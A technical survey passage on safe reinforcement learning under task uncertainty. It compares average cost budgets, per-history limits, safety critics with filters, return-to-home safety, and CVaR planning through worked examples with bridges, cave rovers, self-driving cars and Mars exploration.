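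Recent work learns both parts from data. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) train a network on many constrained tasks and then freeze it. In a new task, the network reads the context, including costs, and the cost it may still incur in the current episode, which starts at a user-set budget $\delta$. It has no explicit belief. The limit applies to the expected cost of each test episode separately, and training enforces it with a single multiplier that tracks the worst episode and penalises only episodes over budget. They report that reward rises and cost falls as the context grows, and that a larger budget makes the agent less cautious. The falling cost also means that the early episodes, in which the agent is still identifying its task, are the most harmful. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also aims to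 improve on unseen tasks within a budget.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) loosens the limit by constraining only the average cost over all test episodes. With ten episodes and a budget of 5, the first episode could have a cost of 50 if the other nine had none. Within an episode, however, the agent tracks a running balance, the budget $\delta$ minus the costs incurred so far, which is the admissible cost without discounting. Before each action, it compares this balance with a pessimistic prediction of future cost, the highest from several critics. If the prediction exceeds the balance by $x$, the agent multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-x}$ before rescaling. An overrun of 1 leaves 37% of the original weight and an overrun of 3 leaves 5%, so a dangerous action becomes unlikely but never impossible. After a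 short period of adaptation, this method matched or lowered the earlier method's average cost on all five benchmarks and raised reward on four. The remaining violations were mostly at budgets near zero, where even a small cost exceeds the limit.

### A budget of 0.2 at the bridge

At the bridge that is rotten with probability 0.2, crossing untested has an expected cost of exactly 0.2 and the highest expected reward of the three plans. An agent with a budget of 0.2 therefore crosses without testing and complies with the rule. The agent incurs no cost if the bridge is sound, but if the bridge is rotten, the agent is certain to fall, at a cost of 1, which is five times the budget.

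A sound bridge from which gusts of wind blow one walker in five has the same expected cost as the doubtful bridge, so the rule treats the two alike. No test will help against the wind, but at the doubtful bridge the agent could use a test to cut its expected cost to a tenth, giving up 0.2 of reward. The rule doesn't require the test because the agent is already within its limit.

A designer can avoid this by setting a lower budget when there is one bridge with known odds. In general, though, when costs are never negative, a budget $d$ on the average guarantees only that the expected cost in a task of probability $b(M)$ is at most $d/b(M)$. For the rotten bridge that limit is 1, which excludes nothing because the agent can fall only once. For a task that comes up one time in a hundred, the same budget of 0.2 would permit an expected cost of 20. The protection is weakest in rare tasks, which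 an agent has also met least often in training.

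## Limiting danger at every belief

A budget on average cost is checked once, at the start, when the agent knows only the prior over tasks. The second definition of safety requires the danger still ahead, given what the agent has learned so far, to stay within a limit at every belief the agent reaches. Supporters of this definition object that a single check lets an agent offset harm in one possible task against safety in another, even after it has learned which of the two it is probably in.

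### The rover in the cave

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the problem with a rover that has to drive through a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but may be rocky, and driving over rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected total cost must not exceed 5. At first the rover considers rocks in tunnel A as likely as not, and its sensor reports the terrain correctly 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, Bayes' rule raises their probability from 0.5 to

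$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8,$$

so tunnel A now has an expected cost of 8. If the sensor reports clear ground, the probability drops to 0.2 and the expected cost to 2.

A cost of 8 is well over the limit, and tunnel B is still open, but the optimal policy under the average budget still drives into tunnel A. The two reports are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an average cost of $(8+2)/2=5$, exactly what the budget allows. The rover therefore updates its belief after the sensor report without changing its action.

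Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In half of all runs, the rover exceeds the limit even though it can predict the violation and has an alternative that would respect the limit. They see the same flaw in policies that choose at random between a high-cost plan and a low-cost one, but requiring deterministic policies would not help, since the rover's plan is already deterministic. The example applies directly to the constrained Bayes-adaptive MDP because the terrain, like the identity of a task in meta-RL, is hidden and never changes.

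### Planning again halfway

In an ordinary MDP, the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal from any state the plan reaches. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and planners depend on it when they work backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. An average budget breaks the principle. A planner that starts when the rocky report arrives, with a limit of 5, chooses tunnel B, while the plan made at the cave's entrance chooses tunnel A. Tunnel A is justified only by the other branch, where the rover expects a cost of only 2, so the planner can't solve the two branches separately.

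*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) had found a failure of this kind in constrained MDPs with no hidden state, and had shown that constraints on each individual run avoid it. Ho and colleagues consider a worst-case limit on every run too strict when part of the state is hidden. In the cave, such a limit would rule out tunnel A whenever the probability of rocks is above zero.

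Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, replied to Haviv that a form of the principle still holds if the constraint changes along the way to reflect how much slack the agent has already used. A similar adjustment in the cave would give the rocky branch a limit of 8 and the clear branch a limit of 2. The original plan is then optimal in both branches. This makes the planning consistent, but the rover still drives over the rocks, so the objection to its behaviour can't rest on Bellman's principle alone.

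Inconsistency matters in practice because many robots replan after every observation. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, criticise several online planners for enforcing the cost constraint only at the root of the search tree. Such a planner predicts that the robot will accept high costs in some later situation, but when the robot gets there, it replans with the constraint back in force and does something else. In a version of the cave with numerical rewards, always taking tunnel A earns 12, and committing to tunnel B at the entrance earns 10 at a guaranteed cost of 5. A rover that heads for tunnel A and replans after the sensor report earns less than the 10 it would have earned by choosing tunnel B at the start.

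### A limit at every history

The remedy of Ho and colleagues is to impose the budget at every history $h_t$ that the policy can reach:

$$W(h_t)+\gamma^t\,V_C^\pi(b_t)\le d.$$

$W(h_t)$ is the cost so far, counting each past action at the cost the agent expected when it took it, and $V_C^\pi(b_t)$ is the expected cost from the current belief onwards. Equivalently, the expected future cost must never exceed the admissible cost, which is the unused part of the budget. After the rocky report, the rover has incurred no cost and its admissible cost is still 5, so it can't take a tunnel with an expected cost of 8. The best plan that satisfies the constraint is to take tunnel B from the start, for a reward of 10.

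Randomising has no advantage under this rule. The agent's action is part of the history, so every action it might draw has to meet the limit by itself, and the agent may as well always pick the best one. The coin-tossing agent from the previous section, which acted at a cost of 1 on a budget of 0.95, would break the rule whenever it acted. Bellman's principle also holds again if the planner uses the belief and the admissible cost together as the state.

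The rule limits the expected harm given what the agent knows at the time, so damage can still occur. If the probability of rocks were 0.4, tunnel A would have an expected cost of 4 and the rover could enter it, although it would hit rocks in two runs out of five.

With discounting, an agent can also raise its admissible cost by waiting, as the robot at the charger did. Ho and colleagues use no discount in the cave, but with $\gamma=0.95$, ten steps of waiting would raise the admissible cost from 5 to 8.35, and the rover could then enter the tunnel it has good reason to think is rocky. The rule allows this, although an optimal rover might not wait, because waiting also shrinks the discounted reward.

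*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) closes this loophole by requiring that, after every reachable history, the expected discounted cost from that point on not exceed a threshold $\theta(s)$ that depends only on the current state. If the threshold at the rocky report is 5, waiting doesn't change it. The agent may still need to remember how it reached its current state. In the paper's example, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and both lead to state 3, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other two. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the action, because that would break the limit for runs that began in state 1. A policy with memory can take it only in runs that began in state 2, and so earns $\gamma/2$ on average. Gan and Mandal prove that finding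 even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, whereas their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with memory in polynomial time. Their model has finitely many, fully observed states, so the algorithm doesn't apply directly to information states, of which there are infinitely many.

### What the stricter limit costs

Ho and colleagues compared their planner, ARCS, with several planners for average budgets. ARCS builds a tree of possible histories and discards any branch in which even the lowest-cost continuation would exceed the admissible cost. The table compares ARCS with one of the other planners, the near-optimal CGCP. Each figure is a mean over 1,000 simulated runs. A run counts as over the limit if its admissible cost ever falls below zero, which happened in none of the ARCS runs.

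| Problem and budget | CGCP's reward | CGCP's cost | CGCP runs over the limit | ARCS's reward | ARCS's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave, 5 | 12.00 | 5.19 | 51% | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Tiger, 3 | −1.69 | 3.00 | 75% | −5.75 | 2.98 |
| Rock collecting, small, 1 | 10.43 | 0.51 | 51% | 6.52 | 0.52 |
| Rock collecting, medium, 1 | 11.98 | 1.00 | 41% | 11.77 | 0.95 |
| Rock collecting, large, 1 | 10.78 | 0.95 | 36% | 6.61 | 0.96 |
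| Three tunnels, 1 | 1.61 | 1.01 | 50% | 1.03 | 0.44 |

In the last problem, the most rewarding tunnel is rocky with probability 0.8. CGCP sends the rover through it in about half of all runs, even when the sensor reports rocks. ARCS never sends the rover through that tunnel, and chooses between the other two based on the sensor's report about the second.

In the other five problems, ARCS hardly changes the average cost. A run counts as over the limit when the agent accepts too much expected cost, even if no damage follows, so these figures show a change in when the agent takes risks more than a reduction in harm. In the tiger problem, the agent incurs a cost of 1 each time it listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, so the budget limits how much information it may gather rather than how much harm it may cause.

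ARCS earns less reward partly because of the stricter rule and partly because of the planner itself. On the medium rock problem with a budget of 1,000, which no plan could exceed, ARCS could guarantee a reward of only 14.9 after five minutes, compared with 23.9 for a planner that ignores costs.

Replanning did not fix the problems with an average budget. A version of CGCP that replanned at every step earned 6.12 in the simplified cave, compared with 10.00 for ARCS. On the small rock problem, replanning raised the share of runs over the limit from 51% to 78% and lowered reward to 1.68. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) presents another fix, which gives each history its own cost multiplier. A single multiplier can make a search too risky in some branches and too cautious in others. Local multipliers reduced the number of simulations wasted on both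 kinds of branch, but the method has no safety guarantee if the search stops early.

Defenders of the average budget can reply that an expected budget is meant to average, and Ho and colleagues themselves call the rover's behaviour "mathematically correct". This reply works for costs such as worn wheels, which an operator can spread over many rovers, and the stricter rule gives up reward for nothing in such cases. The reply is much weaker when the cost stands for an injury, because if a robot's current belief predicts that it will hit someone nearby, that person gains nothing from the robot's good prospects in a situation that did not arise.

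### The probability of never being unsafe

For harm of that kind, Li and colleagues drop the running total of costs. In their formulation each task has a set of unsafe states, and the agent should never enter one. Let $g_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ is safe and 0 if it is not. The safety value of an action $a$ is the probability that the agent stays out of unsafe states forever if it takes $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards:

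$$Q_h^\pi(s,b,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{\infty}g_t\Big].$$

One unsafe step makes the whole product zero, and nothing the agent does later can restore it. The expectation covers both the randomness within a task and the choice of task, which chance draws once from the belief $b$ and then leaves fixed. The best achievable safety value satisfies a Bellman equation over information states:

$$Q_h^*(s,b,a)=g(s,b)\sum_{o}P(o\mid s,b,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_h^*(s',b',a').$$

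Here $g(s,b)$ is 1 if the current state is safe, $o$ is what the agent observes next (a reward, a new state and whether that state is safe), and $b'$ is the belief after that observation. The agent chooses $a'$ after updating its belief, so an observation that locates the hazard raises the value of what follows. An agent that maximises this safety value therefore has a reason to look for hazards, unlike one that maximises only reward.

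Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, had already written safety under partial observation as an expected product. Their controller receives only noisy measurements, so it may not know whether the system has already left the safe region. The usual belief about the current state is therefore not enough for planning, so they derive a summary of the history that also accounts for whether the run has been safe so far. Li and colleagues can use the usual belief because they assume that the agent observes the safety signal in every state it enters, which is not true of a robot that can scratch a cupboard without noticing.

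### Why discounting helps

The Bellman equation above has too many solutions. Setting every value to zero satisfies it, and so does half the true value, because halving $Q_h^*$ on one side halves the other side too. An algorithm that learns by making the two sides agree could therefore settle on the wrong answer. Li and colleagues add a discount factor $\gamma_h$, separate from the one for rewards:

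$$Q(s,b,a)=(1-\gamma_h)\,g(s,b)+\gamma_h\,g(s,b)\sum_{o}P(o\mid s,b,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',b',a').$$

The new first term sets the scale of the value $v$. Where the agent can stay safe forever, $v=(1-\gamma_h)+\gamma_h v$, and the only solution is $v=1$.

The discounted value is still a probability. If the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma_h$ after each step, whatever the agent does, the discounted value equals the probability that the agent enters no unsafe state before the episode ends. Under this assumption, the number of further steps has a geometric distribution, with a mean of 99 when $\gamma_h=0.99$.

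To see why learning now converges, take two different guesses $Q$ and $\tilde Q$, put each into the right-hand side of the equation, and subtract one result from the other. The term $(1-\gamma_h)g$ cancels. What remains is $\gamma_h g$ times an average of differences between best values. The best values of two functions can't differ by more than the functions themselves do at their furthest point, averaging can't increase the difference, and $g$ is at most 1. If $\mathcal T$ stands for one application of the right-hand side, then

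$$\|\mathcal TQ-\mathcal T\tilde Q\|_\infty\le\gamma_h\,\|Q-\tilde Q\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference over all information states and actions. An operation that shrinks every gap in this way is a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same single solution from any starting guess. At $\gamma_h=0.99$ the error halves in about 69 rounds. Li and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the undiscounted one as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1.

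For $\gamma_h$ below 1, though, the two can differ a lot. If every step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation, a violation is certain eventually, so the undiscounted value is 0, while the value at $\gamma_h=0.99$ is 0.91. Discounting is arguably an improvement here, since hardly any real robot could pass the undiscounted test. But a crash certain to happen in 300 steps still gives a value of 0.95, and by the time the value falls noticeably, the agent may have no safe action left.

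### ISDAC and its safety filter

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, describes a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors a running robot and changes its actions when a failure threatens. Some filters simulate the proposed action forward before allowing it. Others adjust actions gently as the robot nears the edge of the safe region. The simplest kind switches to a backup controller when the predicted safety of the proposed action falls below a threshold. All of them have the advantage that the policy that pursues the task can be separate from the mechanism that prevents failures.

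Li and colleagues build a switching filter into their algorithm, ISDAC (Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic), which has one actor-critic pair for reward and another for safety. The encoder follows PEARL's design, so the other networks receive the physical state and one sample of the latent variable instead of the full belief.

The safety critic estimates the discounted safety value. It consists of two networks, and the algorithm always uses the lower of their two outputs. Its training target is

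$$(1-\gamma_h)\,g+\gamma_h\,g\,Q_h\big(s',\pi_h(s',z),z\big),$$

where $\pi_h$ is the safety actor, a deterministic policy whose only aim is to maximise this critic's output. The critic therefore estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe if it takes the proposed action and then abandons the task to concentrate on safety. That is the right quantity for a filter with a backup controller. A critic that assumed the agent would go on pursuing reward would reject actions from which the backup could still recover.

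The task actor is trained to maximise predicted reward plus $\lambda$ times the safety value, with a bonus for varied actions. The primal-dual update adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the safety value at $1-\delta$ or higher, where $\delta$ is a small constant. At every step, the task actor proposes an action. If the safety critic's value for that action is below $1-\delta$, the agent takes the safety actor's action instead. The agent uses this filter both during meta-training and in new tasks.

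Training adjusts a single multiplier according to the average safety value over the training data, so only the filter checks each belief separately. The filter does not guarantee that an action reaches the threshold, because the agent carries out the safety actor's action without checking it. The theorems also assume exact beliefs and values, which ISDAC does not have.

### Two tests on a running robot

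Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs along a line. In the first test, the robot must run forwards or backwards, depending on the task, and its reward grows with its speed in the right direction. Its speed must not exceed 6.0, so safety and reward conflict in both tasks. In the second test, the robot must match a target speed that varies between 0 and 3 from task to task, while the limit is 1.5, so safety and reward conflict only in the faster half of the tasks. The second test has 100 training tasks and 30 new ones.

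The experiments compared ISDAC with PEARL, which ignores safety, and with PEARL-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier to enforce a limit on expected cost. Learning curves show the return and the number of unsafe steps per episode, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. PEARL earned high returns but had severe violations. PEARL-Lagrangian had fewer violations, though still clearly more than zero. ISDAC kept violations near zero in both tests and still earned competitive returns. Its return was about the same as PEARL's at slow target speeds and lower at fast ones, where it sacrificed return to stay under the limit.

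Three seeds are few, but the gap between near-zero and persistent violations is large enough to take seriously. It shows that a safety critic with a filter can do better than an average-cost multiplier. Li and colleagues report no version of ISDAC without the filter, so it is unclear which part is responsible. They also left out gradient-based safe meta-RL methods, which they could not get to perform satisfactorily with the same amount of experience. They don't specify whether the reported violations include the steps that matter most for safe exploration, when the agent was still collecting its first context.

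The tests provide even less evidence about whether staying safe requires inferring the task. Within each test, the tasks differ only in their rewards, so the speed limit and the robot's dynamics are always the same. The true safety value of an action therefore does not depend on the agent's belief about the task. An agent can keep its speed under 1.5 without knowing which way or how fast it is supposed to run. ISDAC has to identify the task to earn reward, but an ordinary safety critic could judge safety from the physical state and the action alone. Testing whether safety depends on the belief would require tasks that differ in what is dangerous.

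### When a stranger's identity changes the danger

Roboticists ran experiments of that kind three years earlier. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a self-driving car and a person crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who can cross at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 metres per second. The car does not know which, and it updates its belief by watching the person move. The person's hidden type corresponds to the task, and it determines which manoeuvres are safe.

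Their method also computes safety over the physical state and the belief together, but for the worst case instead of as a probability. In a simplified form, with $x$ for the physical state, the equation is

$$V(x,b)=\min\Big\{m(x),\;\max_{a}\min_{o\in\mathcal O(x,b)}V(x',b')\Big\}.$$

The margin $m(x)$ measures how far the car is from a failure such as a collision, and is negative once a failure has happened. The value is the smallest margin in the whole encounter when the car chooses its actions $a$ to maximize it and the person chooses their movements $o$ to minimize it. The belief limits which movements the car has to guard against. If the probability of a type falls below a threshold, such as 0.2, the car ignores what only that type could do until the probability rises again. The calculation allows for the possibility that the person exploits this, for example by moving ambiguously to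 keep the car uncertain. With a threshold of zero, the car always guards against every type.

Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated crossings in a small version of the problem that a computer can solve almost exactly. A car that assumed the most likely type failed in 11% of them and took 4.49 seconds on average. A car that guarded against both types throughout never failed but took 6.27 seconds. The belief-based car also never failed, and it took 4.73 seconds. Here inference does contribute to safety, as it let the car avoid failures while crossing almost as fast as the car that assumed the most likely type.

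A larger version, with nine possible destinations for the person, needed neural networks. Against an adversarial person, the belief-based car failed in 5.7% of trials. The car that guarded against everything failed in 22.3% and ran out of time in most of the others. In one run, the person alternated between the two styles of movement to hide their type. The car first turned left, which drew the person into a move that revealed they were a pedestrian, and then passed safely in front. This probe resulted from optimising safety over beliefs, not from explicit programming.

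The guarantee holds only if the person never makes a movement that the car has stopped guarding against. When Hu and colleagues let the adversary make such movements, the belief-based car failed in 36.4% of trials and the fully cautious car in 8.1%.

Hu later measured the safety of such a learned filter by simulating 20,000 encounters with a fixed adversary. There were 438 failures, which guarantees with 99.999% confidence that at least 97.34% of encounters are safe. The figure rose to 99.21% when the filter did not start in situations where a separate classifier predicted that the inference would go wrong. These guarantees apply only to that adversary, but they are more than Li and colleagues offer for ISDAC. The same test would work for ISDAC on a family of simulated tasks.

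### The bridge with a threshold of 0.95

The bridge is sound with probability 0.8. A fall has a cost of 1 and can happen only once, so each plan's safety value is 1 minus its expected cost. The values are 0.8 for crossing at once, 0.98 for testing and 1 for the detour. A filter with a threshold of 0.95 blocks the untested crossing and allows the test, which reduces the agent's expected reward by 0.2.

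An average budget of 0.05 is a weaker requirement than the filter, which checks each action by itself and so always blocks crossing untested. Under the average budget, the agent could randomly choose to cross untested in one run out of six and test in the others. Its expected cost would be $\tfrac16\times0.2+\tfrac56\times0.02=0.05$, and its expected reward would rise from 7.8 to 7.83.

If the agent believes that the bridge is sound with probability $p$, the filter allows crossing when $p$ is at least 0.95. The value of testing is $0.9+0.1p$, so the filter allows the test when $p$ is at least 0.5. Below that, the agent can only take the detour. But testing has a higher expected return than the detour whenever $p$ is above 1/6, so when $p$ is between 1/6 and 1/2, the filter blocks a worthwhile test and the agent takes the detour without learning whether the bridge is sound.

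A limit at every belief can also be looser than a budget. For example, a road might have ten bridges, each rotten with probability 0.04 independently of the others, and an agent might be able to stop safely after any of them. Each crossing has a safety value of 0.96 because the critic assumes that the safety actor will take over afterwards, so the filter allows it. But the task actor goes on to the next bridge, where the filter applies the same limit again without counting the earlier risk. Over ten bridges, the probability of a fall is $1-0.96^{10}$, or about 34%. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) warns against confusing a guarantee that holds at each moment with one that holds over a whole mission. The rule of Ho and colleagues counts the risk already taken, so with a budget of 0.05 it would allow the first crossing and block the second.

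Neither rule protects the agent in each task separately, because both average over the tasks the agent considers possible. Under either rule, an agent that is 96% sure a bridge is sound may cross it, and if the bridge is rotten, the agent is certain to fall.

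## Pessimism about which task it is

The third definition of safety makes it harder for a likely safe task to offset an unlikely dangerous one. The agent plans as if dangerous tasks were more probable than they are under its current belief. It still updates that belief by Bayes' rule, so it stops planning for a danger once the evidence has ruled it out.

### Doubt about the task and chance within it

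A designer has to decide what the agent should be pessimistic about. The windy bridge and the doubtful one both have an expected cost of 0.2. If the agent averages over chance within each task and is pessimistic only across tasks, the windy bridge has a cost of 0.2, because there is only one possible task, and the doubtful bridge has a cost of 1. If the agent looks at the worst 20% of all outcomes, whatever their cause, both bridges have a cost of 1.

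Rigter and colleagues aim to be pessimistic about both chance and uncertainty about the model at once. They note that earlier methods mostly dealt with one or the other. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) also covers both but treats them separately. It uses a general loss function for chance and a risk measure over the posterior for uncertainty about the model, which it estimates from a fixed batch of data.

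Pessimism about chance outcomes can fail badly if the agent trusts its estimate of their probabilities. In a driving problem from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), the short route to the goal passes through a hazard that has been observed only a few times. One agent estimates the crash probability from those observations and guards against the worst outcomes under that estimate. It is unsafe until it has enough observations of the hazard. Another agent uses the same risk measure but keeps a set of plausible crash probabilities, and it avoids the short route even before it has seen a crash.

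### Being able to get home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give an early definition of safety for an agent with a belief over tasks. They observe that most exploration algorithms assume the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually undo any mistake. This assumption fails for a crashed helicopter or a skier in a valley without a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety as the ability to return.

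An agent leaves its home state and follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$. At a random time $T$ an operator recalls it, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is safe at level $\delta$ if

$$\max_{\pi_r}\;\sum_M b(M)\,\Pr\nolimits_M\big(\text{reach home}\mid \pi_o\text{ until }T,\text{ then }\pi_r\big)\;\ge\;\delta.$$

The agent must use the same return policy in every task, because it doesn't know which one it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which the agent is certain that it can return from a state but doesn't know which of two routes leads back. A rule that required only some way back in each possible task would allow the agent to enter that state. They also show that a list of forbidden states and actions isn't enough, since the same action can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one.

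The definition still averages over the belief, so at a level of 0.8 it allows a policy that is certain to strand the agent in a fifth of the possible tasks. Moldovan and Abbeel introduce the pessimism when they turn the definition into something a computer can check.

Checking exactly whether an agent has some chance of getting home, given its belief about the task, is NP-hard. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a journey home. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions, such as "$x$ is true" or "$y$ is false", and a solution is a setting of the variables that satisfies at least one condition in every clause. Each clause becomes a stage of the journey with three passages, and a passage is open only if its condition holds. The agent's belief gives every setting of the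 variables the same probability, so the agent has some chance of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

### The trouble with the average task

Averaging the transition probabilities over the belief and checking safety in the resulting single MDP can make an unsafe policy look safe. In Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample with two equally likely MDPs, repeating one action is safe in the average model but unsafe under the belief.

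For example, suppose that the agent goes through a gate that shuts behind it. With probability 0.5 the gate always opens from the other side, and otherwise it never does. The agent's chance of getting home is therefore 0.5, however often it tries. In the average model, each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.5, so an agent that keeps trying gets home with probability 1. The average model is wrong because it in effect draws a new task at every step, when the real task is drawn only once. A Bayes-adaptive planner avoids this mistake because it infers from one failed attempt that the gate will never open.

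Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average model, which is easy to solve, and add a penalty to each action:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\min\big(0,\;P_M(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the average transition probability. The penalty is zero if all the possible tasks agree on what the action does, and it grows as they disagree. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the average model with this penalty never overestimates the probability of getting home.

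If the gate opens with probability $p$, the penalty for each attempt is $2p(1-p)$. Under the average model, the agent needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so the expected penalties add up to $2(1-p)$, and the estimated chance of getting home is $1-2(1-p)=2p-1$. For a gate that opens with probability 0.8, the true chance of getting home is 0.8, while the estimate is 1 without the correction and 0.6 with it. The corrected estimate of the probability of failure is therefore twice the true value. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid experiments, where it made the agent more cautious than its safety level required.

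After every observation, the algorithm updates the belief, finds the best return policy in the penalised average model, and looks for the most informative exploration policy whose estimated chance of return is at least $\delta$. This policy often chooses at random between actions, as under an average budget. Following it exactly sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly, so the agent takes the safest of those actions instead.

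### Exploring Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could never leave. It knew the terrain roughly from orbital images and measured nearby heights more precisely as it drove. The table shows how much entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the map, had fallen after 15,000 steps.

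| Safety level | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained explorer learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Applying the safety constraint to the plain average model at a level of 0.98 worked no better than having no constraint. The correction term therefore made a practical difference, although the figures come from one stretch of terrain. Among the constrained explorers, those allowed more risk learned much more. A level of 1.0 was impossible because the rover's safe return was never certain.

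The measure of safety suits a rover whose main danger is getting trapped, but a household robot that breaks every glass in the kitchen and then returns to its charger would also count as perfectly safe. Moldovan and Abbeel say their framework also accepts other constraints, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a given set of safe states and actions.

### The worst few per cent of returns

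Rigter and colleagues apply pessimism to the return itself. Their measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du,$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)$ is the lowest value that the return $Z$ stays at or below with probability at least $u$. At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary expected return, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

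At the bridge, crossing untested returns 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Testing returns 9 if the bridge is sound and 3 if it is rotten, and the detour always returns 4. Over the worst half of cases, crossing untested averages $(0.2\times0+0.3\times10)/0.5=6$, testing averages 6.6 and the detour averages 4, so an agent with $\alpha=0.5$ tests the bridge. By the same calculation, the agent crosses untested if $\alpha$ is above 0.8, tests if $\alpha$ is between 0.24 and 0.8, and takes the detour if $\alpha$ is below 0.24.

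CVaR also has an equivalent description in terms of an adversary. The adversary may change the probabilities of outcomes in order to lower the expected return, but may not multiply any probability by more than $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.2$ the limit is a factor of 5, which is just enough to make the rotten bridge certain. Rigter and colleagues show that in a Bayes-adaptive MDP the adversary can divide this factor between the two sources of uncertainty. For any policy $\pi$,

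$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z^\pi)=\min_{w,\,\xi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{w,\xi}[Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad w(M)\prod_{t}\xi_M(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le\frac1\alpha .$$

The adversary multiplies the prior probability of task $M$ by $w(M)$ and the probability of each transition within it by $\xi_M$. The product of these factors along any possible history cannot exceed the limit. With a limit of 5, the adversary could double the probability of a bad task and multiply the probability of bad luck within it by 2.5. If it uses the whole factor of 5 to make the bad task certain, it cannot change the transition probabilities within that task.

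### A game against the adversary

Rigter and colleagues use this description to plan, treating the problem as a game in which the agent chooses an action and the adversary then distorts the probabilities of the next states. The state of the game includes a number $y$, which starts at $\alpha$ and determines how much power the adversary has left. At each step, the adversary may multiply the probability of a next state by any factor $\xi(s')$ up to $1/y$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1, and $y$ then becomes $y\,\xi(s')$. In the branch where the adversary has made the rotten bridge certain, $y$ has risen from 0.2 to 1, so the adversary can change nothing more.

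Their algorithm, RA-BAMCP, explores this game with a tree search like those used for Go. It simulates 100,000 games before the first move and 25,000 before each later one, concentrating on the branches that look best for whichever side is to move. The adversary can choose from a continuous range of distortions, so the search starts with a few and adds more over time, using a statistical model of the results so far to select which ones to try. The search needs the exact posterior at every point in the tree, which rules out complicated priors, and it can't handle large problems.

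Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found a flaw in the mathematical basis. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, they show that tracking $y$ in this way gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy but can fail when used to choose the best one. Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and $\alpha=0.5$. In one state the agent always receives 10. In the other it can take 0 or gamble, losing 50 with probability 0.4 and winning 100 with probability 0.6. Gambling gives a CVaR of −14 and refusing gives 0, so the best achievable value is 0. The game gives 4 because it lets the agent choose whether to gamble after seeing how the adversary has weighted the two states. In reality, the agent must settle on a policy before the adversary responds.

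Hau and colleagues name the method of Rigter and colleagues among those whose claim to optimality fails for this reason. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) later proved that the value computed for a policy of this kind can be higher than its true CVaR but never lower, so the error can only make a policy look less risky than it is. They also found a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best at every level of risk, and recommend training a separate policy for the level that matters.

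### Results on the road

The driving experiment doesn't depend on the disputed step, because Rigter and colleagues measured the returns their planner obtained. A car had to reach a destination over highways, main roads, streets and lanes. The planner started with a prior over the travel times on each type of road and updated it as the car drove. Time on the road reduced the return, and arriving added 80. For each of 2,000 episodes, they drew a new set of travel-time distributions from the prior. The last two rows show a planner that guards against bad luck in the average task but ignores uncertainty about the task.

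| Planner | CVaR, worst 3% | CVaR, worst 20% | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, Bayes-adaptive | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| RA-BAMCP, set to 20% | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
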